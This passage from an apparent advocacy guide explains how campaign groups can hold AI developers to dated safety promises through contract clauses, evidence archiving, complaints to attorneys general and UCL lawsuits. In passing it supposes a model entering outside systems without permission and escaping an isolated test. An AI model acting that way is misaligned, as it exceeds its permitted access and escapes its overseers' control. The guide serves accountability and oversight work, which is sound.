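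A bank that had attached the clauses to its contract could use the connection records to prove a breach. It could end the contract if there was a termination clause, but it would recover little money unless it had suffered a loss. The supplier whose systems the model entered is not a party to the contract, but the contract could state that the owner of any outside system may enforce the fourth clause. That would give the supplier a stronger third-party claim than the workers had in *Doe v. Wal-Mart*.

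Under securities law, investors in a listed company could sue over the July statement only if they lost money because the truth came out, and usually only if the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. One engineer's knowledge may not be enough. Their case would be stronger if an executive had signed the statement after seeing that there was no inspection report.

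### What a firmer promise costs

Company lawyers will resist language like this because each specific term is one the company could breach. Campaigners can offer concessions that leave the duty intact, such as giving the company 14 days to correct a late report without penalty, or letting it redact technical details that would help an attacker. A promise that comes up for renewal after two years is also easier to accept than a permanent one.

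Some companies will say that they cannot take on a burden their competitors avoid. After taking advice on competition law, campaigners could ask several developers to adopt identical clauses that take effect once a stated number have signed up. A firm that has already accepted a rule may want it to apply to everyone. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it the following year. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

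A precise promise may still miss the real risk. OpenAI's memorandum with California required a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and the company met the deadline. But almost all of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board, and the *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The redraft above has a similar gap, because its isolation rule covers only hacking tests and would not stop a company from connecting an ordinary training run to the internet. The one-hour deadline would apply to that run only after a model had escaped.

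A broader duty can help fill such gaps, for example "the Company will take reasonable care to prevent its models from entering outside systems without permission". This is vaguer than the other clauses, but courts are used to deciding whether someone took reasonable care. It also covers dangers the drafters didn't foresee. Campaigners should ask for it alongside the specific clauses and not accept it as a substitute.

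Vague promises can be worth having in other cases too. California's suit concerns OpenAI's assurances, as described by CBS News, that it tested models under strict controls and with constant oversight. "Constant" is not a technical standard, but a company that admits to large gaps in its monitoring will struggle to explain why it used the word. A vague description of current practice, made to customers, is therefore more useful than a vague promise about the future. A vague promise can also be the best available when nobody yet knows how to test for a danger, if the company sets a date for replacing it with a firmer one.

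A developer may refuse to promise anything. By December 2025, twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments, but only twelve had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR. In California, SB 53 stops large developers from staying completely silent, and refusing to make a pledge does not protect any company from nuisance claims or from the UCL's ban on unfair practices. A campaign group may do better to publicise the refusal than to welcome a meaningless pledge, because the group's praise could help the company reassure customers.

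### Keeping evidence

A campaign group should save a promise on the day it appears. The copy should show the full page, the address and the date. The group should also have a public web archive save the page, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the group's word alone. Frameworks are often separate files linked from a web page, and an archive may save the page without the file. The group should also save sales pages and customer emails, because a deception case depends on what the developer told customers.

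ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policies, shows how to establish when a policy changed. It saved OpenAI's page about the Frontier Governance Framework on 2 September 2026 and again on 4 September, and gave each copy a hash, a string of characters calculated from its contents that would change if the copy were altered. Between those dates, OpenAI removed a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident and added one to a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. That change has no obvious legal significance, so someone still has to read each comparison and decide whether a promise has changed.

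A redline is a marked-up comparison of two versions of a document. Johnston, writing on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, pointed readers to a website that offered a redline only for a document's latest version. He said he had made redlines of past versions and would supply them on request. Publishing the whole series is better, because a company may weaken a promise gradually, in steps that can each look minor.

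In an enforcement case, the most important comparison is between what the company did on a particular day and the promise in force that day. The Midas Project made this kind of comparison when it checked three OpenAI system cards against the May framework. Campaigners can keep a simple log of every promise, with its exact words, the date it took effect, what would count as a breach, and when someone last checked.

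Campaigners should assume that the company may one day read their files. While California and Delaware were considering OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project. According to The Decoder, Johnston said the subpoena demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. A group may therefore be unable to keep a promise to protect an employee's identity. Employees are safer getting legal advice and going directly to an official who can receive protected reports. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

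### Filing a complaint

A campaign group's complaint should give an investigator a head start by naming the legal entity, attaching the dated promise, describing the conduct that broke it, identifying the relevant law, and listing the internal records that would settle the matter. It should also separate what the group saw from what it infers, as Florida does in its complaint against OpenAI. The state pleads OpenAI's public statements from its own knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it thinks the allegations are true but has yet to prove them.

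In California, members of the public can report misleading advertising to the Attorney General, either through the page given in his *Consumer Protection* material or by writing to his Public Inquiry Unit. SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents. A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. This channel is only for incidents, so a complaint about a skipped test that has not led to one should go to the Attorney General.

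The group can also send the complaint to the company. Mondaq advises AI companies that they may have to preserve documents once they reasonably anticipate an investigation or lawsuit. If the complaint identifies the missing test, the company will find it harder to claim later that it deleted the records innocently.

Complaints have more influence when an official still has a decision to make. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked California and Delaware to reject a plan to give OpenAI's nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit company. The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring, but they obtained conditions first. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wrote to Attorney General Bonta in May 2026, after he had signed the memorandum and lost most of his leverage. It still had reason to ask him to look again because, as the Economic Security Project pointed out, the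 *Musk v. Altman* trial was producing new evidence.

Campaigners may hear nothing for a long time. When the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. A group that wants a faster answer may consider suing. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and two other nonprofits sued five AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, under the UCL. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

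A private plaintiff under the UCL must have lost money or property, and the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. In 2023, California's Supreme Court ruled in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna that diverted staff time can count as such a loss. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count, so a group that may want to sue should record the hours it spends warning and advising the public separately from its hours on the lawsuit.

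The nonprofits' suit rests mainly on danger to public health and interference with computer systems, and a judge may hesitate to halt an industry on those grounds. A group that can prove a developer broke a dated promise could ask for much less, such as an order to run the test it skipped or to stop telling customers that the test took place.
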